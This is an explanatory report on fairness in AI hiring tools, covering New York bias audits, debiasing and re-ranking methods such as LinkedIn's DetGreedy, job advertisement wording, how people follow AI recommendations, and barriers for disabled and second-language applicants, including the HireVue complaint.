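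The audit used fairly recent data from real applicants, which some audits lack. Workday may not have had to publish it, since HiredScore has said it doesn't believe New York's law covers Spotlight. The audit is reasonable evidence that Workday's own use of the tool did not produce large gaps by gender or race in those five kinds of job.

Workday's results from its own use of Spotlight are very weak evidence about the results other employers would get. Workday states that the results are specific to its own use and that other employers may see different ones. Spotlight grades people against requirements that the employer writes, so a hospital that insists on an unbroken work history could get a low ratio for women. Workday is a software company, so its busiest job profiles probably have little in common with jobs in a warehouse or a nursing home.

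The selection of profiles further weakens the evidence. Requiring enough applicants from every group is statistically sound, but it excludes jobs that few members of some group apply for, and those may be the jobs where a model has the least information about that group. The tests also don't cover every allegation against Workday. Fortune (2025) reports on a lawsuit in which applicants say the company's screening technology discriminated against them by age and disability as well as race. Workday calls the lawsuit "without merit".

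When a tool gives letter grades, the impact ratio can depend heavily on which grades count as a favourable result. Suppose 20 of 100 men and 12 of 100 women get an A, while 50 men and 48 women get an A or a B. The impact ratio for women is 0.60 if only an A counts and 0.96 if a B counts too. An employer who interviews only people with an A needs the first figure.

An employer thinking of buying Spotlight should therefore run the same calculation on its own applicants, separately for each job, with the cutoff set at the grade where its recruiters stop reading applications.

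### What bias audits leave out

Other published audits have similar gaps, and often worse ones. One of the most common is missing demographic data, which 83% of the audits in Gerchick and colleagues' collection reported. Some lacked it for far more applicants than they had it for. To see how much this could matter, the researchers calculated how far each group's selection rate could move if everyone with missing data belonged to it:

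selected ÷ (applicants + missing) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + missing) ÷ (applicants + missing)

If another 50 people in the badge example hadn't stated their group, and all of them belonged to group B, that group's rate could be anywhere from 18.4% (46 ÷ 250) to 38.4% (96 ÷ 250). Group A's rate is 30%, so the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.61 to 1.28. Among the published audits that disclosed how much data was missing, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under the same assumption. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

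A platform can narrow the range because it knows which of the 50 got the badge. If 14 of them did, group B's lowest possible rate is 46 ÷ 236 and its highest is 60 ÷ 214, so the ratio lies between 0.65 and 0.93. This range still leaves the question open, but it rules out an advantage for group B.

Many audits also pool data from different jobs and employers. The insurer Swiss Re's website has an audit by Idiro Analytics (2026) of software from the vendor Phenom, covering almost 12.5 million applications to 260,985 job postings. Chance has little effect on results from a sample that large, but an applicant can't tell from them how the software treats people who apply to Swiss Re. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of software that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, but could still recommend men and women at equal rates overall. Pymetrics's pooled results looked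 acceptable, but if groups had been recommended at equal rates within each position that showed adverse impact, Black applicants would have received 11,513 more recommendations and Asian applicants 29,320 more.

For tools that score people, New York's impact ratio compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) show in *Local Law 144* that this can miss bias elsewhere in the distribution. If half of the men and half of the women score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0, even if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers and all of them are men.

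When an employer has too little real data, it can use test data instead, as 16% of the audit reports did. One auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so the results had no connection with how the tool treats anyone. Synthetic data can be useful if the auditor runs it through the actual product and explains how. Eightfold's *Responsible AI* (2026) at least identifies which data in the audit of its AI interviewer are synthetic. That audit also goes beyond New York's requirements by testing for age.

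### Who chooses the auditor

In New York, the employer hires the auditor, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). In practice, a vendor often commissions an audit that its customers can post. Either way, the auditor's client wants a good result. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, but a customer choosing between two products will notice a low one.

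The auditor also has a lot of discretion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that New York's rules largely let auditors decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. A client who dislikes one firm's approach can hire another, though there aren't many to choose from. Three firms produced 56% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues found, and almost all the employers and vendors with reports for both 2023 and 2024 kept the same auditor.

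One auditor gave tools a "passed" verdict even when most applicants' demographic data were missing, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. This doesn't prove that the auditor was lenient, because companies may fix problems before the final report or decline to use a tool that fails. But job seekers who see only passes can't tell whether the auditor was careful.

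Some auditors try to protect their independence. BABL AI, which audited Eightfold's matching model in 2026, charges a fixed fee that doesn't depend on its opinion, according to Eightfold. But an auditor that hopes to be rehired still has a reason to avoid upsetting its client. A recruitment platform could go further by letting an outside body, such as a disability or First Nations organisation, choose the auditor from a list of competent firms, and by promising before the work starts to publish the full results.

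## Changing rankings, advertisements and human review

A platform that finds a gap between groups can change the data its model learns from, the model itself, or the results that people see. A team would usually try them in that order, because a model trained on bad data tends to repeat its faults. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes how LinkedIn instead left the model behind its recruiter search tool unchanged and reordered the results. The company did this partly because engineers found it easier than removing bias from the training data.

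### Correcting data and labels

SEEK's ranking model learned from past shortlisting decisions, so the most direct remedy is to find and correct the wrong ones. A blind review of rejected applications can identify them. The team would then retrain the model, giving the corrected cases extra weight because a few thousand would otherwise make little difference among millions.

Human review works when employers have made a mistake that other people can recognise, such as overlooking an overseas certificate. It fails if the reviewers don't know the certificate either. It also misses qualified people who never applied, and the team has to repeat the review as jobs and qualifications change.

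Models that write summaries are usually trained to match summaries written by people. At the workshop, SEEK's staff worried about judging advertisement summaries by this standard. To see why, suppose half of a set of advertisements are for childcare jobs and half are for engineering jobs, and all of them offer flexible hours. Human writers mention the hours in 70% of the childcare summaries but only 40% of the engineering ones. A model that always mentions the hours will agree with the human writers 55% of the time. A model that mentions them for every childcare job and no engineering job will agree 65% of the time, so it scores better despite being more biased than the people it copied.

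The team could instead write one list of facts that job seekers need, use it for every occupation, and score summaries on whether they include those facts. People would still choose the facts, but they couldn't apply different standards to childcare and engineering.

### Removing names and proxies

Deleting names from CVs before the model processes them takes little work and stops the model from using the name, but other details can reveal the same information. Dastin reported that Amazon's abandoned tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon made the tool neutral to those terms, but had no guarantee that it wouldn't penalize other terms associated with women.

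A team can check the edited CVs for remaining clues to applicants' sex by training a second model to predict it. If the predictions are much better than chance, the ranking model could be using the same clues. To check whether it is, the team should also compare each group's results before and after the edit. In LinkedIn's similar-profiles feature, fixes that ignored gender closed little of the gap.

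Removing more clues also removes useful information. A postcode can reveal ethnicity, but it also shows whether someone lives near the job. A former treasurer of a Black student association has managed a budget, which an employer hiring a payroll officer would want to know. The team could delete only the word "Black" and keep "treasurer of a student association", but doing this reliably across millions of CVs is harder than deleting names.

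### Changing prompts and model internals

A platform that uses a language model for screening can change the model's instructions in an afternoon, but the results are unpredictable. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) reports tests of remedies for a bias in which models preferred applicants who expressed trust in AI to equally qualified applicants who didn't. One remedy was to tell the model to act as an expert HR professional. The resulting preference scores ranged from −18.9 to 81.6, where zero means no preference and a negative score means that the model had switched to favouring the other applicants. The paper counts a switch as a failure, which is also the right standard for sex and race, because a prompt that turns a preference for men into an equal preference for women has not removed the bias.

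Karvonen and Marks found that simple instructions against bias stopped working in realistic prompts, so they changed the model's internals instead. A language model turns each résumé into long lists of numbers. They found the pattern in these numbers that differed with an applicant's race or sex, and set it to a neutral middle value while the model made its decision. The gaps in interview rates by race and sex fell below 2.5 percentage points in all their tests.

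This method is the more promising of the two, but a platform can use it only on models whose internals it can access, which rules out most commercial models that companies rent over the internet. The team also needs to find a new pattern for each characteristic and each new version of the model. This is relatively easy for race and sex, because names provide plenty of examples, but it would be much harder for disability, which takes many forms and seldom appears on CVs.

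### How LinkedIn re-ranks a list

Re-ranking changes the order of a scored list to meet a stated condition on representation. LinkedIn chose it because it works with any model, runs as a separate service, and comes after other adjustments, such as removing candidates who already work at the recruiter's company. Geyik and colleagues describe it as a "fail-safe" that a company can combine with better data or training.

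They developed several algorithms, and LinkedIn adopted the simplest, called DetGreedy. For each search, it works as follows.

1. Find each gender's share of all the candidates who meet the recruiter's criteria. Call this share p.
2. Put the candidates of each gender in a separate queue, with the highest scores first.
3. For each position k in the new list, calculate p × k for each gender. Rounded down, this is the minimum number of that gender in the first k places. Rounded up, it is the maximum.
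4. If a gender is about to fall short of its minimum, take the next person from its queue.
5. Otherwise, compare the people at the front of the queues and take the one with the highest score, ignoring any gender that has reached its maximum.

In an invented example, women are 40% of the qualified candidates for a job, but the model ranks only two of them in the top ten, at 4th and 9th. The next two women rank 12th and 15th.

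| New place | Minimum number of women so far | Who gets the place | Old place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Man | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | Man | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | Woman | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | Man | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | Woman | 9 |
| 6 | 2 | Man | 5 |
| 7 | 2 | Man | 6 |
| 8 | 3 | Woman | 12 |
| 9 | 3 | Man | 7 |
| 10 | 4 | Woman | 15 |

The top five now has two women and the top ten has four. The men who were 8th and 10th drop to 11th and 12th. Nobody overtakes a higher-scoring person of the same sex, and the first two places don't change.

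The target comes from the recruiter's criteria, so the algorithm can't correct unfair criteria. If a recruiter insists on ten years of unbroken experience, women who took time off to raise children won't count as qualified, and the new list will reflect a pool without them. LinkedIn also has to use gender in every search, whereas an audit needs it only for a test. A platform that relied on a survey answered by 6% of its members would lack this information for most people and couldn't tell where to place them.

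DetGreedy becomes less reliable with four or more groups, because two groups can each need a candidate at the same position to meet their minimums, and only one person can fill it. A platform that combines two sexes with several ethnic groups would soon have this problem. Geyik and colleagues offer another algorithm that always meets the minimums, but in their simulations DetGreedy was significantly better at keeping high-scoring candidates near the top.

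### LinkedIn's live test

LinkedIn tested DetGreedy for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of recruiters. Half, chosen at random, saw results re-ranked by DetGreedy, and the rest saw the model's original order.

With re-ranking, the share of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%. The less well represented gender had on average about 77% of its target share of the top 100 in the original order and about 99% after re-ranking. The number of messages that recruiters sent, and the number that candidates answered positively, didn't change significantly. LinkedIn then introduced re-ranking for all users of the tool worldwide.

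This is strong evidence that re-ranking can work at scale without annoying customers, but much weaker evidence that women benefited, because Geyik and colleagues don't report whether recruiters wrote to more women or hired more of them. The published figures on messages would have looked just as good if recruiters had skipped over the women and contacted the same men as before.

### When a fairer order doesn't change employers' choices

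Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, studied how employers choose from a ranked list of candidates. They recruited 1,079 people online to act as employers choosing helpers for three jobs: moving house, staffing an event and shopping. For each job, participants saw ten real candidates from the freelancing site TaskRabbit, seven men and three women, under new names, and picked four in order of preference. Some participants saw TaskRabbit's order, some a random order, and some a DetGreedy order that put the women in 2nd, 4th and 6th place.

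The table gives the share of women among the people chosen.

| Job | First choice, TaskRabbit order | First choice, fair order | All four choices, TaskRabbit order | All four, random order | All four, fair order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | 10.3% | 27.7% | 23.3% | 27.3% | 28.5% |
| Event staffing | 15.6% | 28.7% | 29.9% | 30.5% | 32.4% |
| Shopping | 20.7% | 27.8% | 28.5% | 31.3% | 32.9% |

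The fair order mostly changed who came first. It had less effect on who made the final four, where a random order did almost as well. A platform could therefore shuffle applicants whose scores are nearly equal, which requires no data on anyone's sex.

The effect also depended on the candidates. In one set, the men had completed far more tasks than the women, and the fair order raised the women's share of the four choices for moving jobs only from 16.5% to 18.4%. In another set, where hardly anyone had experience and TaskRabbit had ranked the women in the last three places, their share rose from 11.9% to 21.6%. In the third set, participants were already choosing many of the women because they had good records, and the women's share for event staffing fell slightly, from 49.2% to 46.9%.

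Some participants also had firm ideas about whether men or women should do a job. Women were less likely to be picked for moving than for event staffing, even after Sühr and colleagues accounted for their records and positions in the ranking. A few participants wrote that they had favoured one sex for one job and "made up for it" in another. The participants were online workers who spent about six minutes on three imaginary jobs, so the exact percentages may not apply to HR managers, but HR managers can ignore a ranking at least as easily.

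### The merit objection

In the invented list, a man falls from 8th to 11th so that a woman can rise from 15th to 10th. He might reasonably complain that he had the higher score and lost his place because of his sex. The employer might also complain that it wanted the best candidates, not a representative sample. The law on such changes varies between markets, but these objections matter even where the change is legal.

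The usual reply is that scores are too uncertain to show who is better. In one of the TaskRabbit lists, the first candidate scored 0.8686 and the tenth 0.8339, and the man in third place was only 0.0017 ahead of the woman in fourth. SEEK's scores predict whether someone will be shortlisted, not how well they would do the job. Scores can also depend on things unrelated to ability. Xu and colleagues found, for example, that they can depend on whether an applicant used the same language model as the employer.

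This reply is only partly convincing. If a score is equally unreliable for men and women, the person with the higher score is still slightly more likely to be the better candidate, and uncertainty alone gives no reason to prefer the woman. The case for moving women up is much stronger if the platform has evidence that its model underrates them, as LinkedIn had for similar profiles. Re-ranking then makes the list more accurate, which serves both merit and fairness. Without such evidence, re-ranking is a choice to value representation, and a platform should say so. It could also limit the harm to individuals by swapping candidates only when their scores differ by less than the model's usual margin of error.

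Employers may not want the kind of diversity that re-ranking provides. Natarajan, Viswanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity is Having the Diversity*, interviewed 15 people who select applicants for scholarship and talent programmes. Nine talked about representing a population, which is roughly what LinkedIn's algorithm does. Eight wanted a group with different perspectives. Six wanted to judge applicants in light of their circumstances, for example by giving more credit for good grades to someone from a poor family. All 15 considered socioeconomic background important. Eleven mentioned race, but none said they would explicitly select for it.

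Several of them rejected the idea that merit and diversity compete. One said that family income and national context were "messing up" the measurement of what selectors care about. On this view, knowing an applicant's circumstances improves the assessment of merit. A platform could act on this without changing anyone's rank, by letting applicants explain that they studied while working full time.

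Natarajan and colleagues also showed 13 of the selectors six software designs. Ten preferred the one that displayed how each applicant would change the make-up of the group. This design suits a scholarship programme choosing dozens of people, but a freight company hiring one payroll officer has no group to balance.

### Rewriting job advertisements

Re-ranking can't help women who never applied, so many employers try to attract them by rewording their advertisements. In 2011, Gaucher and colleagues reported that women found advertisements less appealing when they contained stereotypically masculine words, such as "competitive" and "dominant". Software companies now sell programs that find such words and suggest neutral ones. But participants in the 2011 research rated invented advertisements, so it didn't test whether rewording leads more women to apply.

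Field evidence on rewording advertisements to attract women has been disappointing. Castilla and Rho (2023), in *The Gendering of Job Postings in the Online Recruitment Process*, studied 296,000 US job postings and 487,000 job seekers. A typical increase in feminine wording, one standard deviation, was associated with a rise of only 0.3% in the probability that a woman rather than a man would enquire, according to MIT Sloan's *Altering gendered language in job postings doesn't help attract more women*. In an experiment, they then showed about 1,500 people a feminine, masculine or neutral version of an advertisement for a part-time research assistant. The wording made no significant difference to whether women applied.

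The experiment included only people who had already clicked to learn more about the job. Wording might matter more to people still deciding whether to click. Women also found the job more attractive than men did, so the results provide little evidence about engineering or mining.

Two later experiments, both in languages with gendered job titles, suggest that wording can sometimes matter. *Spillovers and Scalability in Job Ad Experiments* (Del Carpio and Fujiwara, 2023) reports an experiment on Get on Board, a Latin American platform for technology jobs. In 2020 the platform randomly chose half of its 2,535 new advertisements and replaced masculine forms such as "ingeniero" with neutral ones such as "ingeniera/o". Overall, the share of women among applicants didn't change. But where few similar advertisements posted around the same time had neutral wording, the share rose by 3.7 percentage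 points, from a base of 14.6%.

Del Carpio and Fujiwara think women treat neutral wording as a sign of what the employer is like. In a second experiment, women trained for technology jobs expected firms that used neutral wording to have a more inclusive culture and a better work-life balance. If they are right, one employer may attract more women by changing its wording, but if a recruitment platform automatically changes every advertisement, women can no longer use the wording to tell employers apart.

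Gorny, Nieken and Trenkle (2026), in *The Gender of Opportunity*, experimented with 1,898 advertisements on a German platform, changing only the job titles in 894 of them, for example from "Entwickler" to "Entwickler:in". Again, the change had no overall effect. But in business and management jobs, the new titles brought in about 2.4 more applications from women per advertisement, an increase of nearly 50%, and men applied as often as before. The new titles had no clear effect in marketing and sales or in IT as a whole.

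Gorny and colleagues suggest that the signal works best when women are unsure what to expect from an employer. Women in IT may be too pessimistic to believe it, and women in marketing may already expect to be welcome. This is plausible, but the researchers hadn't predicted which category would show an effect, and one positive result out of three could partly be luck. A platform could repeat the experiment cheaply with its own advertisements.

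Neutral wording costs almost nothing and seems to do no harm, so it is worth using, though there is little reason to expect much from it in English. Frank Dobbin, a sociologist at Harvard, told MIT Sloan that recruitment aimed directly at women has a huge effect on who joins a company. This suggests that platforms should work on who receives an advertisement before they work on its wording.

### Changing what employers see

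SEEK's "high-fit" labels and AI-written summaries can influence employers before they open a CV.

AI-written summaries of applicants can vary with the applicant's name. In an example from *Bias in the Tails* (2026), GPT-4o-mini matched one candidate to a job's "collaborative and innovative environment" and another, whose name suggested a different race and sex, to its "collaborative and communicative aspects". On a scale of how much agency the wording conveys, the first summary scored 0.97 and the second 0.06. This example is extreme, and a busy recruiter might not notice the difference. Still, a platform can easily withhold names from the model when it writes summaries, and link each statement to the part of the CV that supports it.

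Recommendations have a larger effect. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people screen résumés for 16 occupations. Each time, participants had four minutes to choose three of five male candidates. Two candidates were White and two belonged to one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and these four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unsuitable. Participants first chose without help, then with recommendations from a simulated AI system that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased.

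Participants showed no significant racial preference when they received neutral recommendations or none at all, but they largely copied the bias in biased recommendations. In well-paid occupations, the moderately biased system favoured White candidates about 74% of the time, and participants favoured them 75% of the time. Participants favoured White candidates 90% of the time when the system recommended only White candidates, and 9% of the time when it recommended only non-White candidates.

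Distrusting the system's recommendations only partly protected people from their influence. Participants who called the recommendations poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates for well-paid jobs when the system recommended only non-White candidates. Taking a test of unconscious associations before screening seemed to raise the selection of candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes by about 13%, but the individual comparisons behind that figure were not statistically significant.

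The experiment probably exaggerates how closely a real employer would follow the software. The four good candidates were equally qualified, so participants lost nothing by using the recommendation to break the tie. They also weren't choosing their own colleagues. But ties are common near the top of a long list, and recruiters are often short of time. Aylin Caliskan, one of the researchers, says in *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) that getting real hiring data is "almost impossible".

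### Whether a human makes the decision

SEEK states that its services make no final hiring decisions. A person may formally make those decisions, but Wilson and colleagues show that this person may follow the software very closely. They argue in Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* that this makes rules requiring a human in the loop inadequate.

The experiment with TaskRabbit candidates showed that people don't always follow software's rankings. A fairer order influenced participants less when they had their own views about who should move furniture. Human review can leave the software's bias in place and add the reviewer's own, so a platform can't assume that an employer will correct a biased list or respect a fair one.

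A platform can test whether its labels and rankings affect whom employers shortlist. For a random half of vacancies, it could hide the "high-fit" labels and put applicants in random order, then compare the shortlists with those from the other half. If employers shortlist fewer older applicants when they see the labels and rankings, for example, the platform is partly responsible, even though an employer made every choice. If the shortlists are equally unbalanced in both halves, changing the model will probably not be enough, and the platform could try asking employers to write down their criteria and assess each application against them before they see any label.

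## Removing barriers for disabled applicants and second-language speakers

A better ranking can help only people whose applications reach the employer. Selection rates usually leave out everyone who gave up before that point, so a platform can report equal rates even if it loses many disabled applicants and second-language speakers.

### How equal selection rates can hide a gap

Suppose an employer asks applicants to fill in a form, take a timed test and record a video interview. At the start, 1,000 applicants say they aren't disabled and 200 say they are. Each percentage in the table is a share of the people who completed the previous step.

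| Step | Not disabled | Disabled | Disabled rate ÷ other rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 200 | |
| Finish the form | 900 (90%) | 150 (75%) | 0.83 |
| Finish the test | 800 (89%) | 120 (80%) | 0.90 |
| Finish the interview | 750 (94%) | 75 (63%) | 0.67 |
| Get shortlisted | 150 (20%) | 15 (20%) | 1.00 |

The employer shortlists 20% of finishers in both groups, which gives a perfect impact ratio of 1.0. But 75% of the non-disabled applicants finished, compared with 37.5% of the disabled ones. Multiplying completion by selection gives the true rates among starters:

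- Not disabled: 75% × 20% = 15%
- Disabled: 37.5% × 20% = 7.5%

The gap is 7.5 percentage points, and the impact ratio is 0.50.

The ratios in the last column multiply to the same 0.50, so the team can see that the interview lowers the overall ratio the most. If disabled applicants finished the interview as often as everyone else, and the employer still shortlisted 20% of finishers, the overall ratio would rise to 0.75. Fixing the form as well would raise it to 0.90.

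Some applicants give up for ordinary reasons, such as finding a better job, so the team should compare the groups and not expect everyone to finish. The figures also leave out people who saw the advertisement but never started an application. Diversity Council Australia's *AI in Recruitment* reports that a quarter of Australians face systemic barriers to being online and using technology. Other people may stay away by choice. In *Why AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Are More Dangerous to Employers*, Creel and Rynarzewska report that about two-thirds of Americans say they wouldn't want to apply to an employer that uses AI to make hiring decisions. Some of them would probably apply anyway if they needed the job.

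Figures on how many applicants abandon AI assessments and interviews are scarce. For *Algorithm-facilitated discrimination*, Sheard (2025) interviewed 23 people in Australia about AI hiring systems between March 2022 and March 2023, including 13 recruiters who had used them. One recruiter said that 50% of candidates dropped out of his online assessment, and another reported 90% for a video interview. Both mainly recruited health workers from South-East Asia and India. The first blamed a lack of motivation, while the second stopped using the interviews. Neither gave a rate for native English speakers, so it is unclear whether language was the reason.

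Sheard found participants largely through her own contacts and LinkedIn, and many described harms they could imagine rather than harms they had seen. The interviews are therefore more useful for identifying barriers than for showing how common they are.

### Forms, advertisements and career gaps

A screen reader reads a web page aloud, using labels in the page's code. If a form field has no label, a blind applicant hears that there is a box but not what to type in it. Sheard cites research by Diversity Council Australia that found inaccessible form fields on job applications, along with pages that time out, images without descriptions, videos without captions and forms that only work with a mouse. Any of these can prevent someone from completing an application. Automatic checkers can find a missing label, but they are much worse at judging whether a label makes sense.

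An advertisement can put people off before they reach the application form. At the SEEK workshop, staff wrote about job seekers who wanted to know whether a job allowed adjustments (changes to a job or hiring process that remove a disadvantage for a disabled person). Suppose the freight company's advertisement for a payroll officer doesn't mention that the office is up a flight of stairs, but asks for a driving licence out of habit. A wheelchair user might not learn about the stairs until she arrives for an interview, and a blind payroll officer who could do the job might not apply. The platform could have employers state the physical demands of the job, say whom to contact about adjustments, and confirm that the job requires a driving licence if they ask for one.

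Penalising gaps in CVs can hurt disabled people as well as parents, because someone may have stopped work to manage a disability, as Sheard's interviewees pointed out. Recruiters can filter candidates on LinkedIn by years of experience and by year of graduation, which reveals their approximate age. One recruiter believed she could put any screening question on SEEK, including a discriminatory one, though she had never tried.

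Sheard's view that employment gaps are unlikely to matter to job performance is too sweeping, since a payroll officer who has been away for eight years may not know the current tax rules. But the employer can test her knowledge directly, and the platform can count her years of relevant experience without penalising the break.

### Timed tests

Recruiters often set the time limits themselves. One recruiter Sheard interviewed allowed 30 seconds for warm-up questions in a video interview and two minutes for questions about past behaviour. A careers coach said clients often didn't know the limit in advance and were "pretty much cut off halfway through" their answers. Someone with a stammer, or someone translating in her head, might need three minutes to give an equally good answer.

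A time limit is easier to defend if the job requires speed, but even then the test may measure the wrong thing. One employer gave candidates for an administrative job a quick-fire test of typing accuracy and attention to detail. It didn't show how well a disabled candidate would type with the equipment she would have at work.

Another coach, who works with disabled people, described an autistic student with top grades who had failed about 23 psychometric tests. This is one person's account of one client, and other factors may have contributed. The coach also said that graduate employers who use the same test supplier can reuse a candidate's score for 12 months, so one bad score could rule someone out of several jobs.

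Some tests may come close to diagnosing a disability. In October 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union, a US civil rights group, asked California to investigate Emotify, a test from Criteria Corporation in which candidates match facial expressions to emotions. According to ACLU (2026), the test closely mirrors clinical tests for autism and may screen out qualified autistic people. This is so far only an allegation, but an employer can reasonably ask whether reading faces in photographs is relevant to a job such as payroll.

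All the recruiters in Sheard's study who had used AI hiring systems said that disabled applicants could ask for adjustments, but hardly anyone did. Some applicants don't trust the employer or don't want to seem a burden. Others don't know what the test involves until they are taking it, and by then it is too late to ask. An employer that receives few requests therefore shouldn't conclude that few people need adjustments.

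### Speech recognition in interviews

HireVue, a US company, sells software that records applicants' answers to set questions. When an employer uses its automatic scoring, speech recognition turns each answer into text, which a language model then scores. A transcription error can lower the score even if the applicant answered well.

Researchers measure these errors with the word error rate:

Word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

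According to Sheard, HireVue reported in 2022 an average word error rate of less than 10% when transcribing English speakers in the United States. For non-native speakers, the rate ranged from 12% to 22% depending on their country of origin, and was highest for people from China. At these rates, a transcript of a 200-word answer would contain about 44 errors for a speaker from China and fewer than 20 for the average American.

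HireVue defended its figures by noting that other services got as many as 45% of words wrong for Chinese speakers. This is a good reason to choose HireVue over those services, but it doesn't help an applicant whose rival's transcript has half as many errors. HireVue estimated that human transcribers get 5% to 10% of words wrong, but said they would be too slow and expensive for millions of interviews.

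Speech recognition has probably improved since 2022, but employers often have no way to tell by how much. Two recruiters in Sheard's study asked their suppliers whether accents put candidates at a disadvantage. One supplier said its system was "really good at understanding accents", but neither produced any evidence.

Speech recognition may have much higher error rates for deaf speakers. ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) cites Zhao and colleagues (2024), who found that several systems performed ten times worse for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers, getting half their words wrong on average. It also cites Koenecke and colleagues (2020) on racial disparities in speech recognition.

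None of these figures shows how many marks an applicant loses to transcription errors. Mishearing "the" probably does little harm, but an answer could lose its whole point if the software mishears "reconciled the accounts". A supplier could measure the effect by having people correct the automatic transcripts of 200 answers from second-language speakers and scoring both versions. If the corrected versions score higher, transcription errors are lowering applicants' marks.

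Perfect transcripts would not remove every language barrier. One recruiter in Sheard's study worried that software might reward people who call an experience "awesome" over people from other backgrounds who just say they liked it. Only 6% of the applicants whose interviews HireVue used to train its scoring came from Australia and New Zealand, compared with 78% from North America. A 2020 audit of HireVue found that some answers were too short to score, and the company discovered that minority candidates gave such answers more often. Sheard suggests warning candidates in advance that very short answers can't be scored, or prompting them to say more, which would help everyone.

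Some jobs require clear spoken English. For those, an employer can ask a person to listen to the recording and judge whether customers would understand the applicant, which is better than relying on a transcript full of software errors.

### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

The 2025 complaint concerns a woman known as D.K., who is Deaf and Pawnee and speaks English with a deaf accent. She began working tax seasons for Intuit, a financial software company, in late 2019. By 2021 she was helping to lead a team of about 400 people, and she received a bonus every year. The rest of this account is her side, as told by the ACLU.

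Intuit used software to check whether staff followed their scripts with customers. The software mistranscribed D.K.'s speech and gave her a low score, so Intuit moved her from phone calls to online chat. In 2023 she warned the head of Intuit's accessibility team that HireVue's interviews might exclude disabled applicants, but she never heard of any action in response.

The next year, D.K.'s manager encouraged her to apply for a promotion, and Intuit sent her to a HireVue interview. The invitation mentioned timed questions and gave an address for technical support, but it didn't include any information about adjustments. D.K. asked for a person to caption the interview. Intuit told her she could turn on subtitles in HireVue, but there was no such option when she started. She relied on her web browser's automatic captions, which made mistakes with complicated words.

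Intuit rejected D.K. in August 2024. In September she received feedback advising her to give more concise answers and "practice active listening". In a statement on the ACLU of Oklahoma's website, she called that comment "deeply offensive".

On March 19, 2025, her lawyers filed a complaint with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, alleging discrimination based on disability and race. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told HR Dive that the complaint was "entirely without merit" and that "Intuit did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment". Intuit also said the allegations had no merit and that it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates.

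If Friedman is right, most of the argument about speech recognition and scoring no longer applies. D.K. believed that HireVue's software had generated her feedback, but she inferred this from the email's return address and generic wording. Her complaint about captions doesn't depend on AI, because a recorded interview without them is a barrier for a deaf applicant whether a person or software scores it. Neither company explained in its statement to HR Dive why she couldn't turn captions on.

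No outcome appears to be public. Bussing writes in *What's Up with AI and HR Tech Litigation?* that outsiders can see little of the agency process, and expects a settlement. Colorado gives the Division 450 days to resolve a case, according to the Denver magazine 5280. That period, counted from the filing date, ended in June 2026, but the Division has often missed its deadlines.

A decision against D.K. would be weak evidence that her account is false. Between fiscal years 2016–17 and 2024–25, the Division found probable cause in an average of only 2.67% of workplace cases. In one case that 5280 describes, an investigator told a woman's lawyer that the agency would find no cause. She took the case to court, and a jury awarded her more than a million dollars.

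### What job seekers consider unfair

D.K. objected to how Intuit assessed her as well as to the result. Many job seekers had similar complaints in Reddit posts analysed by He and colleagues. The researchers started with 388,108 posts from 2019 to 2023 and removed deleted ones, which left 216,441. They labelled 1,000 posts by hand to train and test a classifier, which classed 13.2% of all the remaining posts as being about fairness in hiring.

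That percentage is a rough estimate. The researchers took half of the labelled posts from a search for words such as "bias" and "unfair", so the classifier probably raises more false alarms among ordinary posts than it did in testing. This matters less for the themes they identified, because they discarded irrelevant posts while reading. They stopped reading once 100 further posts had produced no new kinds of complaint.

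He and colleagues counted a post as relevant if it concerned the hiring procedure, its outcome, how people treated the applicant, or the information she received. By this definition, an employer that hides its time limits can be unfair even if it hires the right person.

One group of complaints, which the researchers call interaction bias, concerned how applicants communicate and present themselves. Posters worried that employers judged them on subjective impressions instead of qualifications, and that employers would work out things they hadn't disclosed, such as their age from their education. One asked whether it was risky to mention being a mother in an interview.

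The posts are good evidence of what job seekers resent, but most posters couldn't know why an employer had rejected them. People with little English are also unlikely to post on an English-language forum, so the study probably misses some of the applicants who struggle most with interviews.

Other research that He and colleagues cite suggests that people dislike video screening more than résumé screening. But another study found that short videos and live streams made job hunting easier for older people. Dropping video would therefore remove a barrier for some applicants but create one for others, which is a good argument for letting applicants choose whether to use it.

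### Testing the application with the people it excludes

Diversity Council Australia recommends involving excluded people in the design of recruitment tools from the beginning. For a platform, the most useful first step is to pay disabled people and second-language speakers to apply for a realistic test vacancy, using their own devices and software. The test should cover every step of a real application, including the advertisement, account creation, emails, tests, interview and any page on the employer's own site. For example, a deaf tester would immediately notice if spoken questions had no subtitles.

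A few testers can find the worst faults. If a fault stops one in three screen-reader users, the chance that at least one of five testers will encounter it is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 87%. For a fault that stops one in ten, the chance is only 41%, and the team would need about 20 testers to raise it to 88%. The testers should also have different disabilities and first languages, because five blind testers won't notice missing captions.

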